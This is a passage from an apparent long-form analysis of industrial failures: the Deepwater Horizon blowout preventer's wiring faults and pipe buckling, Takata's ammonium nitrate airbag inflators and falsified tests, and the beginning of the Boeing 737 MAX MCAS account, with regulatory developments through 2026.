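Both pods were faulty. In the blue pod, examiners found wires that were loose, broken or in the wrong place. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board believes these wires falsely signalled that the rig had lost contact, so the pod kept running and checking for a loss of hydraulic pressure until its 27-volt battery ran flat. In the yellow pod, somebody had connected one coil of the crucial valve backwards. When both coils received current, their magnetic fields cancelled out and the valve stayed shut.

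The yellow pod probably worked anyway because one of its 9-volt batteries was also failing. With one computer dead, only one coil received current, so nothing opposed it and the valve opened. The two faults happened to cancel each other out, according to *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014).

A proper test should have revealed both faults. Cameron's procedure and a 2002 Transocean bulletin both required technicians to energise the two coils together after rebuilding a valve, which would have exposed the wiring mistake at once. Transocean's emails suggest that someone had rebuilt this valve on the rig, but the company could find no record of a test. The crew tested the preventer every week, as US rules required, but for the blind shear ram they could use a low-pressure setting that worked through a different valve. No rule or recommended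 industry practice called for a test of the deadman system. Years of successful weekly tests therefore provided no evidence about the valve needed in an emergency. The miswiring was an unknown flaw and a typical latent condition.

### Effective compression

When engineers recovered the blowout preventer, they found that the drill pipe had bent to one side inside it. Part of the pipe lay beyond the reach of the ram's blades, so the ram had squeezed and punctured the pipe but could not cut through it and seal the well.

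The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that a difference in pressure had probably bent the pipe. No pipe is perfectly straight. Where one curves slightly, the wall on the outside of the curve is a little longer than the wall on the inside, so pressure within the pipe pushes on a larger area there and tends to bend it further. Engineers treat this as if something were pushing on the pipe's ends, and call the result *effective compression*. A standard formula for the effective force along the pipe is

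F_eff = F − p_i × A_i + p_o × A_o

Here F is the actual pull along the pipe, p_i and p_o are the pressures inside and outside it, and A_i and A_o are the cross-sectional areas within its inner and outer walls. If F_eff falls far enough below zero, the pipe buckles, even if nothing is pushing on its ends.

When the pipe rams sealed the well, the pressure in the drill pipe at the surface rose from no more than 1,800 psi to over 5,000 psi. A 5½-inch drill pipe of a common weight has an internal area of about 18 square inches, so the rise had roughly the same effect as pushing on the ends of the pipe with more than 55,000 pounds. Meanwhile, the pressure outside the pipe, above the rams, was falling as the riser emptied onto the rig. Buckling also depends on how firmly other parts hold the pipe, and the Board modelled this separately. Its models showed the pipe could have bent out of reach of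 the cutting blades while the well was shut and seemed safe, with no sign that the crew was likely to notice.

On this account, the crew were right to close the pipe rams, but doing so bent the pipe. The deadman system then fired the blind shear ram into the bent pipe and reopened the well, which the crew had closed a few minutes earlier.

### The examination at Michoud, and the dispute over timing

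Salvage crews raised the preventer on 4 September 2010 and took it to NASA's Michoud plant in New Orleans. The Coast Guard and the offshore regulator, which were running a joint investigation, hired the Norwegian firm Det Norske Veritas (DNV) to examine it. The Chemical Safety Board attended the first phase of testing. In March 2011, at BP's request, the court handling the civil lawsuits ordered a second phase. The court excluded the Board from this phase and barred DNV from interpreting the results, though the Board later obtained the data.

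The second phase revealed the wiring faults and a mistake in the first phase. A switch on DNV's test equipment selected whether one coil or both were energised, and DNV had the two settings reversed. Earlier reports therefore stated that the yellow pod's valve opened with both coils on, when, with one exception, it had opened only with a single coil on.

Most other investigators thought that the escaping oil and gas, or a load on the pipe's ends, had bent the pipe, and that the ram had closed on 22 April, when a robot submarine triggered another of its emergency systems. Video supports the claim that this system fired then. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board accepts that it did, but thinks the ram had already partly closed on the night of the explosion. Transocean also believed that the deadman had fired that night, but attributed this to the blue pod, and argued that the pod's battery had run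 down afterwards.

The Board had more data than most earlier investigators and raised a good objection to their main explanation. In its models, the flow alone was too weak to buckle the pipe. Another theory was that the pipe's own weight pushed it down after its support on the rig collapsed. The Board thought this unlikely but could not rule it out without performance data that Cameron and BP did not provide.

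The Board's evidence on when the ram fired is weaker, because it depends on the condition of one small battery. In the first deadman test at Michoud, the ram closed only after a delay, and in the next two it closed at once. The Board's explanation is that the battery still had some charge months after the accident and died during the first test. If so, it must have been too weak to run its computer on the seabed in April 2010 but strong enough to do so later in a warm building. That is possible because cold reduces a battery's output, and the water at the wellhead was about 2°C while the building was about 21°C. The electronics gave off some heat, and a witness in the lawsuits put their temperature on the seabed at about 16°C, but the Board calculated that this was still cold enough to matter. When engineers tested the yellow pod on a ship in May 2010, the valve would not open. That result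 is consistent with a battery that had recovered in the warmth, but also with one that had worked all along, in which case the ram would probably not have closed on 20 April. The Board called its explanation the most likely one but did not claim to have disproved the others.

### What people knew beforehand

Fred Bartlit, chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, disclosed the cement tests in a letter in October 2010. Halliburton had run four stability tests in February and April, and only the last showed that the mix would hold (WBUR, 2010). BP received one result before the blowout, in an email on 8 March, and it suggested that the cement foam was unstable. Neither company acted on it, so it was a misjudged finding. The other failed tests were unshared findings because Halliburton had not told BP about them. Halliburton itself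 may not have had the successful result before its crew pumped the cement.

The Commission also asked Chevron, another oil company, to test the recipe. Gardner's *Cement Testing Results* (2010) reported that Chevron's laboratory could not produce a stable foam from cement and additives that Halliburton had supplied. Bartlit acknowledged that laboratory tests cannot perfectly reproduce conditions in a well, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tests before Deepwater Horizon explosion showed faulty cement, panel says* (2010).

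Halliburton denied that unstable cement had caused the blowout and, in a statement carried by gCaptain (2011), accused the Commission of leaving out information the company had provided. But ENR's *Halliburton Rebuts Contention It Botched Gulf Mud Mix* reported that Halliburton also admitted it had not tested the final mix for stability before using it. That admission is more damaging than Chevron's result because it does not depend on how well a laboratory can imitate a well. The Commission published its main report in January 2011 and Bartlit's full account a month later, according to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* (2011). Bartlit could not establish exactly how the cement had failed. The Commission also could not find out whether Halliburton's staff had broken company rules, because Halliburton provided no documents or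 testimony on that point and Congress had not given the Commission the power to demand them.

The Commission also publicised a near miss. On 23 December 2009, the crew of another Transocean rig, working for Shell in the UK North Sea, were replacing mud with seawater after a successful negative-pressure test. A barrier that had passed the test then failed, and oil and gas came up the well before the crew closed it. Transocean prepared a presentation on the incident, and on 14 April 2010 it sent an advisory to some of its North Sea rigs warning that tested barriers can fail. The Deepwater Horizon crew received neither. Transocean argued that the incident was different because it happened at a later stage of work on the well and involved another kind of barrier, but the Commission considered these differences cosmetic.

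The Commission had the stronger argument, because the useful lesson was to keep watching for inflow after a successful test, whatever the barrier is made of. Like United's warning about the approach to Dulles, this lesson was not shared with the people who needed it, even though here they worked for the same company. The North Sea incident was also not isolated. Transocean's own records for 2009, cited by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, list six occasions when fluids got past a blowout preventer and released mud and gas onto a rig. We do not know whether the advisory would have changed anything on Deepwater Horizon, whose crew had many other documents to read.

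Regulators and companies had also had reasons to doubt shear rams. West Engineering Services, a consultancy, had studied 14 new rigs for the US regulator in 2002. Half had not tested whether their rams could cut the pipe they would be using, and once the consultants allowed for conditions at depth, only three had shown that they could. In June 2010 The New York Times reported on a confidential study that DNV had carried out for Transocean the year before. It had found 11 cases in which deepwater crews lost control of a well and turned to the blowout preventer, and in five of them the preventer failed to bring the well under control. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 77%. Even the lower figure is far above the one in 100 that Norwegian industry guidance allows for sealing a well around a pipe. (The guidance sets no figure for cutting one.)

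The people responsible for safety had these findings but misjudged them, and kept treating the ram as a dependable last resort. The regulator had partly responded by requiring companies to show that their rams could cut the pipe in use. But at a public hearing of the joint investigation in May 2010, the official who had approved BP's drilling permit testified that he had not asked for that proof.

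Transocean had a more specific warning about Deepwater Horizon. For most of the drilling at Macondo, the crew used 6⅝-inch pipe. Under Cameron's 2007 guidance, the blind shear ram could not reliably cut pipe that large. Emails obtained by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board show that at least one senior supervisor on the rig knew this. Transocean's workaround was to cut the pipe with a stronger ram and then close the blind shear ram, but the deadman system could not do that. The Board found no written assessment of the risk by either company. There was some reason to trust the ram, since Cameron's 2001 manual listed 6⅝-inch pipe as cuttable and the ram had cut a pipe of that size in 2003. The pipe in the preventer on 20 April was 5½ inches across, so this flaw played no part in the accident.

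The buckling mechanism came closest to being unknown before the accident. Engineers had understood effective compression since at least the 1960s and allowed for it in pipelines, well casing and risers, but the industry had largely not applied it to drill pipe inside a blowout preventer, and nobody seems to have raised the possibility until after the blowout. The Board slightly overstated the explanation's novelty by presenting it as a new finding. Stress Engineering Services, a contractor, had already suggested it to Transocean, which printed the analysis in an appendix to its 2011 report but did not adopt it.

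The civil trial added evidence about the negative-pressure test. At about 8:52 p.m., probably a minute or so after the well began to flow, a BP supervisor on the rig discussed the two conflicting readings by phone with a BP engineer in Houston. The engineer replied that a properly arranged test could not produce that combination, but neither of them stopped the work. The judge, Carl Barbier, gave this call considerable weight when he ruled in September 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent. He assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. Hindsight bias is less of a worry here than usual, because the engineer recognised the contradiction during the call, almost 50 minutes before mud reached the rig floor.

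Prosecutors proved one case of deliberate concealment by Halliburton, but it happened after the explosion. Halliburton had recommended 21 centralisers, collars that hold the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can spread evenly around it, and had publicly blamed BP for using six. In May 2010 Halliburton's staff ran computer simulations with each number and found little difference. A manager had them delete the results. The company pleaded guilty in 2013 to destroying evidence and agreed to pay the maximum fine, $200,000. The deletion does not show whether anyone had hidden a danger from the crew before the explosion, and the deleted results concerned the centralisers rather than the unstable foam.

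### Regulation since the spill, and its state in 2026

In 2010, the Minerals Management Service both leased seabed to oil companies and regulated their safety. The National Commission found that combining these duties had caused "internal tensions and a confusion of goals" and left the agency more open to outside pressure. In 2011 the government split the work between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

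New rules required at least two independent barriers when a crew completes or abandons a well, and shear rams strong enough to close against the highest pressure expected at the surface. A 2016 rule also required equipment that keeps the pipe within reach of the blades, and gave companies several years to install it. The first Trump administration relaxed parts of that rule in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened some of them in 2023. In 2014 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board warned that even the new tests of deadman systems could miss faults like those on Deepwater Horizon. A pod with a reversed coil and a dead battery would pass a test that checks only whether the ram closes, as the yellow pod did at Michoud.

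In April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would reunite the two bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration, promising better coordination "while maintaining all existing regulatory protections" (Bloomberg Government, *US Seeks to Streamline Offshore Management in Regulator Overhaul*, 2026). The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law notes that conflicts of interest were among the reasons for abolishing the old agency (*DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE*, 2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on 10 July (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). The new agency has since monitored the evacuation of rigs ahead of a hurricane (Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, *MMA Monitors Gulf of America Oil and Gas Activities*).

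The National Commission's lead investigator called the merger plan "exceedingly reckless", according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, an article posted by Rep. Huffman's office. Walter Cruickshank, a longtime offshore regulator, thought a well-designed agency could still keep its focus on safety. Separate bureaus alone would not have found a reversed coil in 2010, because no rule required anyone to look for one. But the Commission said such gaps in the rules existed because an agency in charge of leasing had little incentive to fill them, and the merger puts leasing and safety back in one agency.

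The Chemical Safety Board, which identified the buckling, also has an uncertain future. It cannot fine anyone or issue rules, and it took four years to publish its findings on the preventer, partly because Transocean disputed its authority and did not fully comply with its subpoenas. A federal court ordered Transocean to comply in 2013, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2014. The White House under President Trump had repeatedly tried to abolish the Board, but Congress gave it $14 million for fiscal year 2026, as Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reported. Trump signed the bill in January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

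The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* shows that the president again proposed giving the Board no money for 2027. The House bill would provide $8 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies*. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on 12 November, while the year's budget was still unfinished.

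## Takata's airbag inflators, 2000 to 2026

Takata, a Japanese maker of car parts, sold carmakers around the world tens of millions of airbags that shared a flaw, whereas the faults in Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer affected one rig. In some crashes the airbag exploded and threw pieces of metal at the person in front of it, sometimes killing them. Takata had also falsified test results, but the evidence only partly supports blaming the deaths on concealment, because the falsified results mostly concerned problems other than the fatal flaw.

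### Why Takata chose ammonium nitrate

When a car's sensors detect a crash, they send a signal to the *inflator*, a steel canister containing pressed wafers or tablets of propellant. The propellant burns, producing gas that fills the bag. The canister has to withstand the pressure of the burning, and the bag has to fill within a few hundredths of a second.

Until the late 1990s most inflators used sodium azide, which is highly toxic and turns only about 40% of its mass into gas. In June 2000 Takata began making inflators with a propellant based on ammonium nitrate, which is common in fertiliser. Its US subsidiary, TK Holdings (2016), explained the switch in a report that its lawyers wrote for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The new propellant turned 92% of its mass into gas and produced fewer toxic fumes. This allowed inflators to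 be smaller and lighter, and they were cheaper too, according to *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a report by the minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

Ammonium nitrate crystals were known to change form at certain temperatures, including about 32°C, which the inside of a parked car often passes. Each change alters the crystals' volume, so a propellant wafer can develop tiny cracks. Takata prevented this by adding potassium nitrate. The Fraunhofer Institute for Chemical Technology, a German laboratory that Takata hired, later tested propellant from recalled inflators and found that the crystals had stayed stable.

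Takata's engineers also knew that moisture could change how the propellant burned. A report from 2000 recommended that workers expose the propellant to the air for no more than 24 hours when the humidity was below 30%, and no more than 15 minutes when it was above 60%. Once the propellant was in a car, only the canister's seals kept it dry.

### How the propellant aged

The seals slowed moisture but did not keep it out for the life of a car. In hot, humid places, water vapour seeped into some inflators over several years. Repeated heating and cooling helped the water move into the main propellant, whose wafers gradually became more porous. A porous wafer has more surface for the flame to reach, so it burns too fast.

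A small change in the surface can have a large effect on the pressure. Rocket engineers approximate the speed at which a solid propellant burns as

burn rate = a × P^n

where P is the pressure and a and n depend on the propellant. The amount of gas produced each second is proportional to the burning surface, S, multiplied by the burn rate. The amount that escapes through the canister's holes is proportional to P. The pressure settles where the two are equal:

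S × P^n ∝ P, so P ∝ S^(1/(1 − n))

If n is 0.5, doubling the burning surface quadruples the pressure. An inflator burns out too quickly for the pressure to settle completely, so this is only a rough guide. But it explains how a wafer that looks almost normal can burst a steel canister.

Takata had tested the propellant harder than its customers required. It baked samples at 107°C for up to 816 hours and put them through 305 temperature cycles, when carmakers usually asked for 400 hours and 200 cycles. The samples barely changed. But the standard tests did not include years of humid air combined with daily temperature swings, and Takata and Fraunhofer concluded around the end of 2015 that those tests did not reproduce the moisture found in inflators from real cars. As with the Comet's cabin, a demanding test had given false confidence because its conditions differed from ordinary use.

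In May 2016 NHTSA, advised by the propellant expert Harold Blomquist, concluded that ruptures in Takata's front-airbag inflators that used ammonium nitrate without a drying agent were likely caused by a combination of time, temperature cycling and exposure to the environment, mainly humidity. NHTSA expected all of these inflators to become unreasonably dangerous eventually, so the flaw was in the design and not only in a few bad batches.

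The risk of a rupture varied widely between cars. In June 2016 NHTSA announced that laboratory tests of inflators from certain Honda and Acura cars of model years 2001 to 2003 had put the chance of a rupture as high as 50% when the airbag fired. The highest rates come from a small group of old inflators with manufacturing problems as well as long exposure to humidity. NHTSA tells owners that the vast majority of Takata airbags will work as expected, and that it is safer to leave a recalled airbag connected than to disable it.

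### Eleven years of partial explanations

The first known rupture on the road was in a BMW in Switzerland in May 2003. The inflator was only 17 months old, and Takata concluded that a worker had overloaded it with propellant. The first in the United States was in a 2002 Honda Accord in Alabama in May 2004. Takata never obtained that inflator, and tentatively concluded from a few photographs that this rupture was also an anomaly. Honda notified NHTSA, but its notice was one of 245 injury or death reports filed that year.

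Inflators ruptured in three more Hondas in the first half of 2007. From then on, Takata repeatedly found a manufacturing fault that could explain the known ruptures, and carmakers recalled the vehicles it might have affected. Then an inflator outside the recall would rupture. The table combines TK Holdings' explanations with recall figures collected by Senate Commerce Committee staff.

| Period | Takata's main explanation | US recall |
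|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | Propellant became damp in the factory | 3,940 Hondas |
| 2009–2010 | An old press had made wafers that were not dense enough | About 440,000 Hondas, then all driver-side inflators with wafers from that press |
| 2011 | Records might have confused that press with another | All driver-side inflators with propellant made while the press was in use |
| 2013 | An operator could switch off a press's quality check; wafers sat in damp air over weekends | Some passenger-side inflators from six carmakers |
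| 2014 | Long exposure to humid climates | Regional recalls in the most humid places |

Two drivers apparently died from inflator ruptures in 2009, the first known deaths in the United States. That November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Honda's first two recalls had been prompt and wide enough. It closed the inquiry in May 2010, satisfied on both points.

In that inquiry, NHTSA asked whether other carmakers had bought similar inflators. Takata replied that about 448 inflators of a related type had reached the United States in another company's cars, and that none of these had malfunctioned. It did not mention the Swiss rupture, which involved an inflator of the same type made about two months later. A Takata engineer later wondered whether the answer had been incomplete, but decided that it was accurate because the Swiss inflator came from outside the production period in question.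 That reading of the question is defensible, but the omission deprived NHTSA of evidence that the problem might extend beyond Honda.

NHTSA's decision to close its inquiry in 2010 probably looked more reasonable at the time than it does now. The ruptures it knew of were in Hondas, and the suspected press seemed to account for them. Its failure to reopen the inquiry in 2013 is harder to defend, because by then Takata had told it about six ruptures of passenger-side inflators and two separate manufacturing problems, at plants in Washington state and Mexico, that affected several carmakers.

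In Florida in August 2013, a driver's airbag ruptured in a 2005 Honda Civic that no recall had covered. By May 2014 Takata knew of six such cases in Florida and Puerto Rico, and suspected the climate. NHTSA opened a full investigation on 11 June 2014. That autumn, after a crash killed Hien Tran in Florida, police at first treated her death as a homicide because the airbag had left wounds in her neck that looked like stab wounds, as Good Morning America reported.

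In November 2014, after a rupture outside the humid regions, NHTSA demanded a national recall of certain driver's airbags. Takata refused, arguing that the data did not support it. NHTSA began fining the company $14,000 a day in February 2015 for incomplete answers, although Takata said it had handed over almost 2.5 million pages. In May 2015, Takata agreed to national recalls covering nearly 34 million inflators.

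### A warning from Takata's own tests

Each manufacturing fault was real or at least plausible, which made it an effective decoy, Turner's term for a problem that distracts from a larger one. Takata's factories had many such faults. In March 2011, a supervisor at the plant in Monclova, Mexico, that assembled many of the inflators sent an email with the subject "Defectos y defectos y defectos!!!!" after a carmaker received a badly welded inflator. The next month he reported finding chewing gum in one. Emails obtained by the Senate Commerce Committee indicate that Takata stopped its global safety audits from 2009 to 2011 for financial reasons. When the audits resumed, the auditor found poorly closed bags of ammonium nitrate at Monclova and noted that the report would not go to headquarters in Tokyo.

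These were serious lapses, but better factories would not have removed the flaw. Takata had a more relevant warning in 2007 and 2008, when some samples of a newer version of the ammonium nitrate propellant burned too aggressively in laboratory tests after repeated heating and cooling. In March 2008, an expert at a Japanese university suggested that the temperature changes were drawing moisture to the propellant's surface and causing the ammonium nitrate to recrystallise, which could make it burn faster. Takata reduced the permitted moisture and put a drying agent in the new inflators, which then passed the tests.

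This was months before Honda's first recall. Takata had seen moisture and temperature changes damage a close relative of the propellant in cars already on the road, whose inflators had no drying agent. But it believed the moisture in the new samples came from the factory, not from outside air, so a well-made older inflator seemed safe. According to TK Holdings, the company began to consider outside moisture in the newer inflators only after the early ruptures. In late 2009, at a carmaker's request, it calculated how much moisture could leak in and concluded that the amount would never exceed the limit.

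On this account, the 2008 result was misjudged. It seems to have been closer to the mechanism that caused the deaths than any test result Takata is known to have falsified.

### How the falsified tests came out

Carmakers required Takata to pass two rounds of tests before selling an inflator. The first checked the design, and the second checked that the factory could produce it reliably. In February 2000, four months before production of a new driver's inflator was due to start, a customer told Takata to change the shape of its wafers. Takata's engineers had preferred another shape because they worried that the density of wafers in the customer's shape would vary. Takata didn't have enough time for the normal tests, so it ran the second round on inflators from a trial line, with wafers from a laboratory press.

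Three of the inflators ruptured in late May. Production began in June anyway, and the final report to the customer, dated 23 June, omitted the ruptures and contained other false data. Two engineers documented the discrepancies that autumn, but TK Holdings found no sign that anyone acted on their reports or gave them to the customer. Takata also left ruptures out of its reports on passenger-side inflators that year.

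Little of this was public before 2014. That November, The New York Times published claims by two former employees that Takata had secretly tested 50 airbag inflators from scrapyards after the Alabama rupture in 2004, and that two had cracked. The former employees said engineers began designing fixes, but executives stopped the work and ordered technicians to delete the data. Takata told the Senate Commerce Committee that it had not tested scrapyard airbags in 2004.

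If the tests took place as described, Takata concealed an alarming result. Two failures in 50 fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, and even the low end, one in 200, would be intolerable for a safety device. But Honda, after originally saying that it told Takata about the Alabama rupture in May 2004, confirmed at a Senate hearing that it had done so only in May 2005, so Takata could not have been responding to that rupture in 2004. This does not disprove the former employees' account, since they may have confused the year or the reason for the tests, but no document in the Senate reports confirms it.

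The documents on falsified test reports are much stronger evidence. The Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff reviewed more than 13,000 documents for their first report and published a second in February 2016 with further emails and memos. In 2004 an engineering manager complained about sending data to colleagues "so they can 'selectively modify' however they see fit". In January 2005 Bob Schubert, an airbag engineer, listed eight changes to the test reports for one type of inflator, including failures that Takata had reported as passes. He called the result "a clear misrepresentation of the facts". In 2006 another manager wrote that colleagues had "cherry picked" results and intimidated someone into creating "fictitious" reports.

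Takata told the Senate staff that it couldn't substantiate the 2004 allegation, and that the people who wrote the 2006 emails had no first-hand knowledge and had exaggerated. These replies are less convincing as an answer to Schubert, who had compared particular reports with the original data. A later presentation contradicts Takata's claim that the worst manipulation was in 2000. It shows that in 2010, after two recalls and two deaths, Takata staff in Japan altered poor results for an experimental inflator before sending them to Honda. Takata pointed out that this inflator never went into production.

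In January 2017 Takata agreed to plead guilty to wire fraud in the United States, and it entered the plea in February. It admitted deceiving carmakers with false test reports to sell its inflators, and agreed to pay $1 billion: a $25 million fine, $125 million for people injured by its airbags and $850 million for carmakers. Prosecutors also charged three former executives. Because the charge was fraud, the government did not have to prove that the false reports caused any deaths.

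### Did the concealment cause the deaths?

Takata argued in its defence that the falsified results concerned a different fault. It traced the ruptures in the 2000 tests to grinding one of the propellant's ingredients more finely, which it had done so that the powder would flow better through the press. It stopped doing this in October 2000 and repeated the full set of tests. By March 2001, no inflator made the new way had ruptured.

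The defence needs checking because Takata stood to benefit from it and paid the experts who supported it. One of them, a statistician at the Georgia Institute of Technology, compared inflators made with and without the fine grinding and found no difference in how often they ruptured on the road. Evidence that does not depend on these experts also supports the defence. The ruptures that prompted NHTSA's investigation in 2014 included ones in a 2005 Civic, a 2005 Mazda 6 and a 2006 Dodge Charger, all built years after the grinding stopped. NHTSA's conclusion about ageing applied to every front inflator without a drying agent, regardless of how Takata had prepared the ingredient.

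If Takata had reported the three ruptures honestly in June 2000, the customer would probably have delayed the inflator until Takata fixed the grinding problem. But the ageing mechanism was apparently still unknown, and the tests did not reproduce years of humidity. The corrected version would have passed those same tests, and the fatal flaw could have reached the road a few months later.

That is the most favourable case for Takata, and it assumes that the customer would have been satisfied with the second set of tests. A carmaker that knew a new propellant had burst its canister weeks before production might have asked for tests of how moisture and ageing affected it, or bought from a competitor that used a different propellant. Carmakers could also have interpreted the 2007 ruptures differently if they had known about the earlier ones. Instead, they were judging whether a product they believed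 to be sound had a few bad batches. By falsifying the reports, Takata withheld evidence its customers needed to decide how far to trust the propellant and the company.

In 2013, when Takata was deciding which passenger-side inflators to recall, a director in its inflator business refused to present the proposed limits of the recall to a carmaker. In personal notes quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee, he called the basis for one limit "a blatant misrepresentation of the production records" and warned that the recall might miss dangerous inflators. He reported this to a senior vice president, who sent someone else to the meeting. In June 2014, Takata told carmakers that some of its records were too incomplete to show which batch of propellant each inflator contained, and five carmakers widened their recalls.

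There is good evidence that concealment made the danger harder to recognise, and some evidence that it left dangerous cars out of a recall. The evidence does not support the broader claim that concealment caused the deaths as a whole. No source identifies anyone who would have lived if the 2000 reports had been accurate, partly because nobody can know what an accurately informed carmaker would have done.

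### Why the deaths continued after the exposure

When Takata accepted national recalls in 2015, there were not nearly enough replacement parts, so NHTSA had to ration them. It divided the country into three zones by heat and humidity and put the oldest cars in the hottest places first. The deadlines for having parts ready ran from March 2016 to September 2020.

Some owners received a new copy of the same flawed inflator while they waited for a permanent replacement. The propellant takes years to deteriorate, so a new inflator was much safer than an old one. However, those cars needed a second repair, and the last recalls of these "like for like" parts came only at the end of 2019. Senate staff had warned in 2015 that Takata was making hundreds of thousands of replacements a month without having identified the cause of the ruptures.

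Many recalled cars have not been repaired. CarPro's *Takata Airbag Updates and Recall Guide* (2025), citing NHTSA, reports that 69% of recalled US airbags had been repaired. The oldest cars, which are the most dangerous, have often changed hands several times, so carmakers' letters go to previous owners. EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* reports that FCA, which makes Chrysler and Dodge cars, had replaced more than 6.6 million inflators by February 2026 but still had about 225,000 unrepaired vehicles. On 1 December 2026, Eric Green, the trustee of a fund for victims, asked US states and territories to refuse to renew a car's registration until the owner had completed the repair.

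Warning the owner does not always prevent a death either. NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* describes a death in a 2006 Ford Ranger that was already under a "do not drive" warning.

Responses outside the United States could come late, as France's did. The French transport ministry has linked 51 accidents and 23 deaths to ruptured airbags, according to Jaussaud (2026), in *Airbags Takata*, published on 27 November. Forty-six of the accidents and 20 of the deaths were in overseas territories, several of which have hot, humid climates. Garages had repaired two million vehicles in France since the end of March 2025, more than a decade after NHTSA opened its full investigation. In July 2026, Caradisiac's *Airbags Takata* reported that 1.3 million potentially dangerous cars were still on French roads.

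In France, since 1 January 2026, a car under a "stop drive" order, which tells the owner not to use it until it has a new airbag, automatically fails its periodic inspection if it has not been repaired. The owner may not drive it from the day after the inspection, according to Journal Auto's *Archives des airbag takata*. Loupia (2026), in *Takata*, found that about 10,000 French owners of Saabs had to pay for their own replacements because no legal entity remained to organise a recall. In October 2026 Stellantis, which owns Opel, told owners of certain Opels in Algeria to stop driving them immediately, according to Bouchaala (2026), in *Six Opel à ne plus conduire en Algérie*.

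French investigators are asking what carmakers knew. A judge in Paris has been examining possible endangerment since April 2025, and three possible cases of involuntary manslaughter since that July. The deaths were in Martinique in 2021, the Hautes-Pyrénées in 2023 and the Marne in June 2025. Police searched Stellantis's offices in 2025 and those of Joyson Safety Systems, the successor to Takata's business, on 9 November 2026. Stellantis says it complied with the law. Separate inquiries concern Toyota, Volkswagen and BMW. A source close to those inquiries told the news agency AFP that they focus on what the carmakers did after learning of the problem. Many drivers still did not know about the flaw at that point.

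In the United States, NHTSA lists 28 confirmed deaths and at least 400 alleged injuries, and news reports in late November and early December 2026 still gave those figures. Adding the French ministry's count brings the total for the two countries to 51 deaths. The older worldwide total of "at least 36" in Transport Topics' *US Reports 28th Death From Exploding Takata Air Bag Inflators* is therefore out of date. Official counts can lag by years; the 28th US death on NHTSA's list, for example, was a driver killed in Alabama in 2018.

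All 28 of those deaths involved inflators without a drying agent. But in November 2026, Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million vehicles with inflators that do contain one, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026). Independent laboratories had found early signs that the propellant in some of these inflators was deteriorating. The Senate staff had urged NHTSA to phase them out too in 2016, when Takata could still sell them indefinitely under existing contracts. This time the carmakers issued the recall before any inflators in the affected vehicles had ruptured, although Toyota did not expect to have replacement parts until early 2027.

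## The Boeing 737 MAX from design to grounding, 2011 to March 2019

The Boeing 737 MAX began carrying passengers in May 2017 and had its first fatal crash 17 months later, whereas Takata's propellant took years of humid weather to become dangerous. On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Software called MCAS had pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Within nine days, Boeing and the FAA had worked out the essentials of the problem and warned airlines, but they let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. On 10 March 2019 a false reading from one sensor again led MCAS to push the nose down, this time on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed, killing 157 people. As with the DC-10's cargo door after Windsor, the people responsible knew about the flaw before the second accident.

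### Why the MAX needed MCAS

By 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient version of the A320, the 737's main rival. Boeing decided it did not have time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger, more efficient engines on the 737, a design from 1967. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation, the engines of the previous model, the 737 NG, already hung only 17 inches above the ground. Boeing therefore had to mount the larger ones further forward and higher up, which changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres.

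The changes appeared at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A 737 measures it with two sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose that swing to follow the airflow. If the angle gets too large, air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the aircraft stalls, losing lift and starting to fall. At high angles of attack, the MAX's nose tended to rise further when pilots added thrust. In a tightening, high-speed test manoeuvre called a wind-up turn, the pilots also felt the control column go slack as they pulled it back. FAA rules require a smooth response, partly because a slack column makes it easy to pull too far. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem.

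Boeing then turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The tail of a 737 has a horizontal stabiliser, a small wing that an electric motor can tilt. Hinged elevators behind it move with the pilot's column. Pilots *trim* the aircraft by tilting the stabiliser until they no longer have to push or pull on the column. When the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down. The pilot then had to pull harder to keep the nose up, as on earlier 737s.

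### How one bad sensor could overpower the pilots

The first version of MCAS acted only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing extended it to low speeds because test pilots had found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a slow stall. G-forces are not high in a slow stall, so Boeing dropped the g-force condition. Slow air also pushes less on the tail, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

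The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, the system had no check to catch the error.

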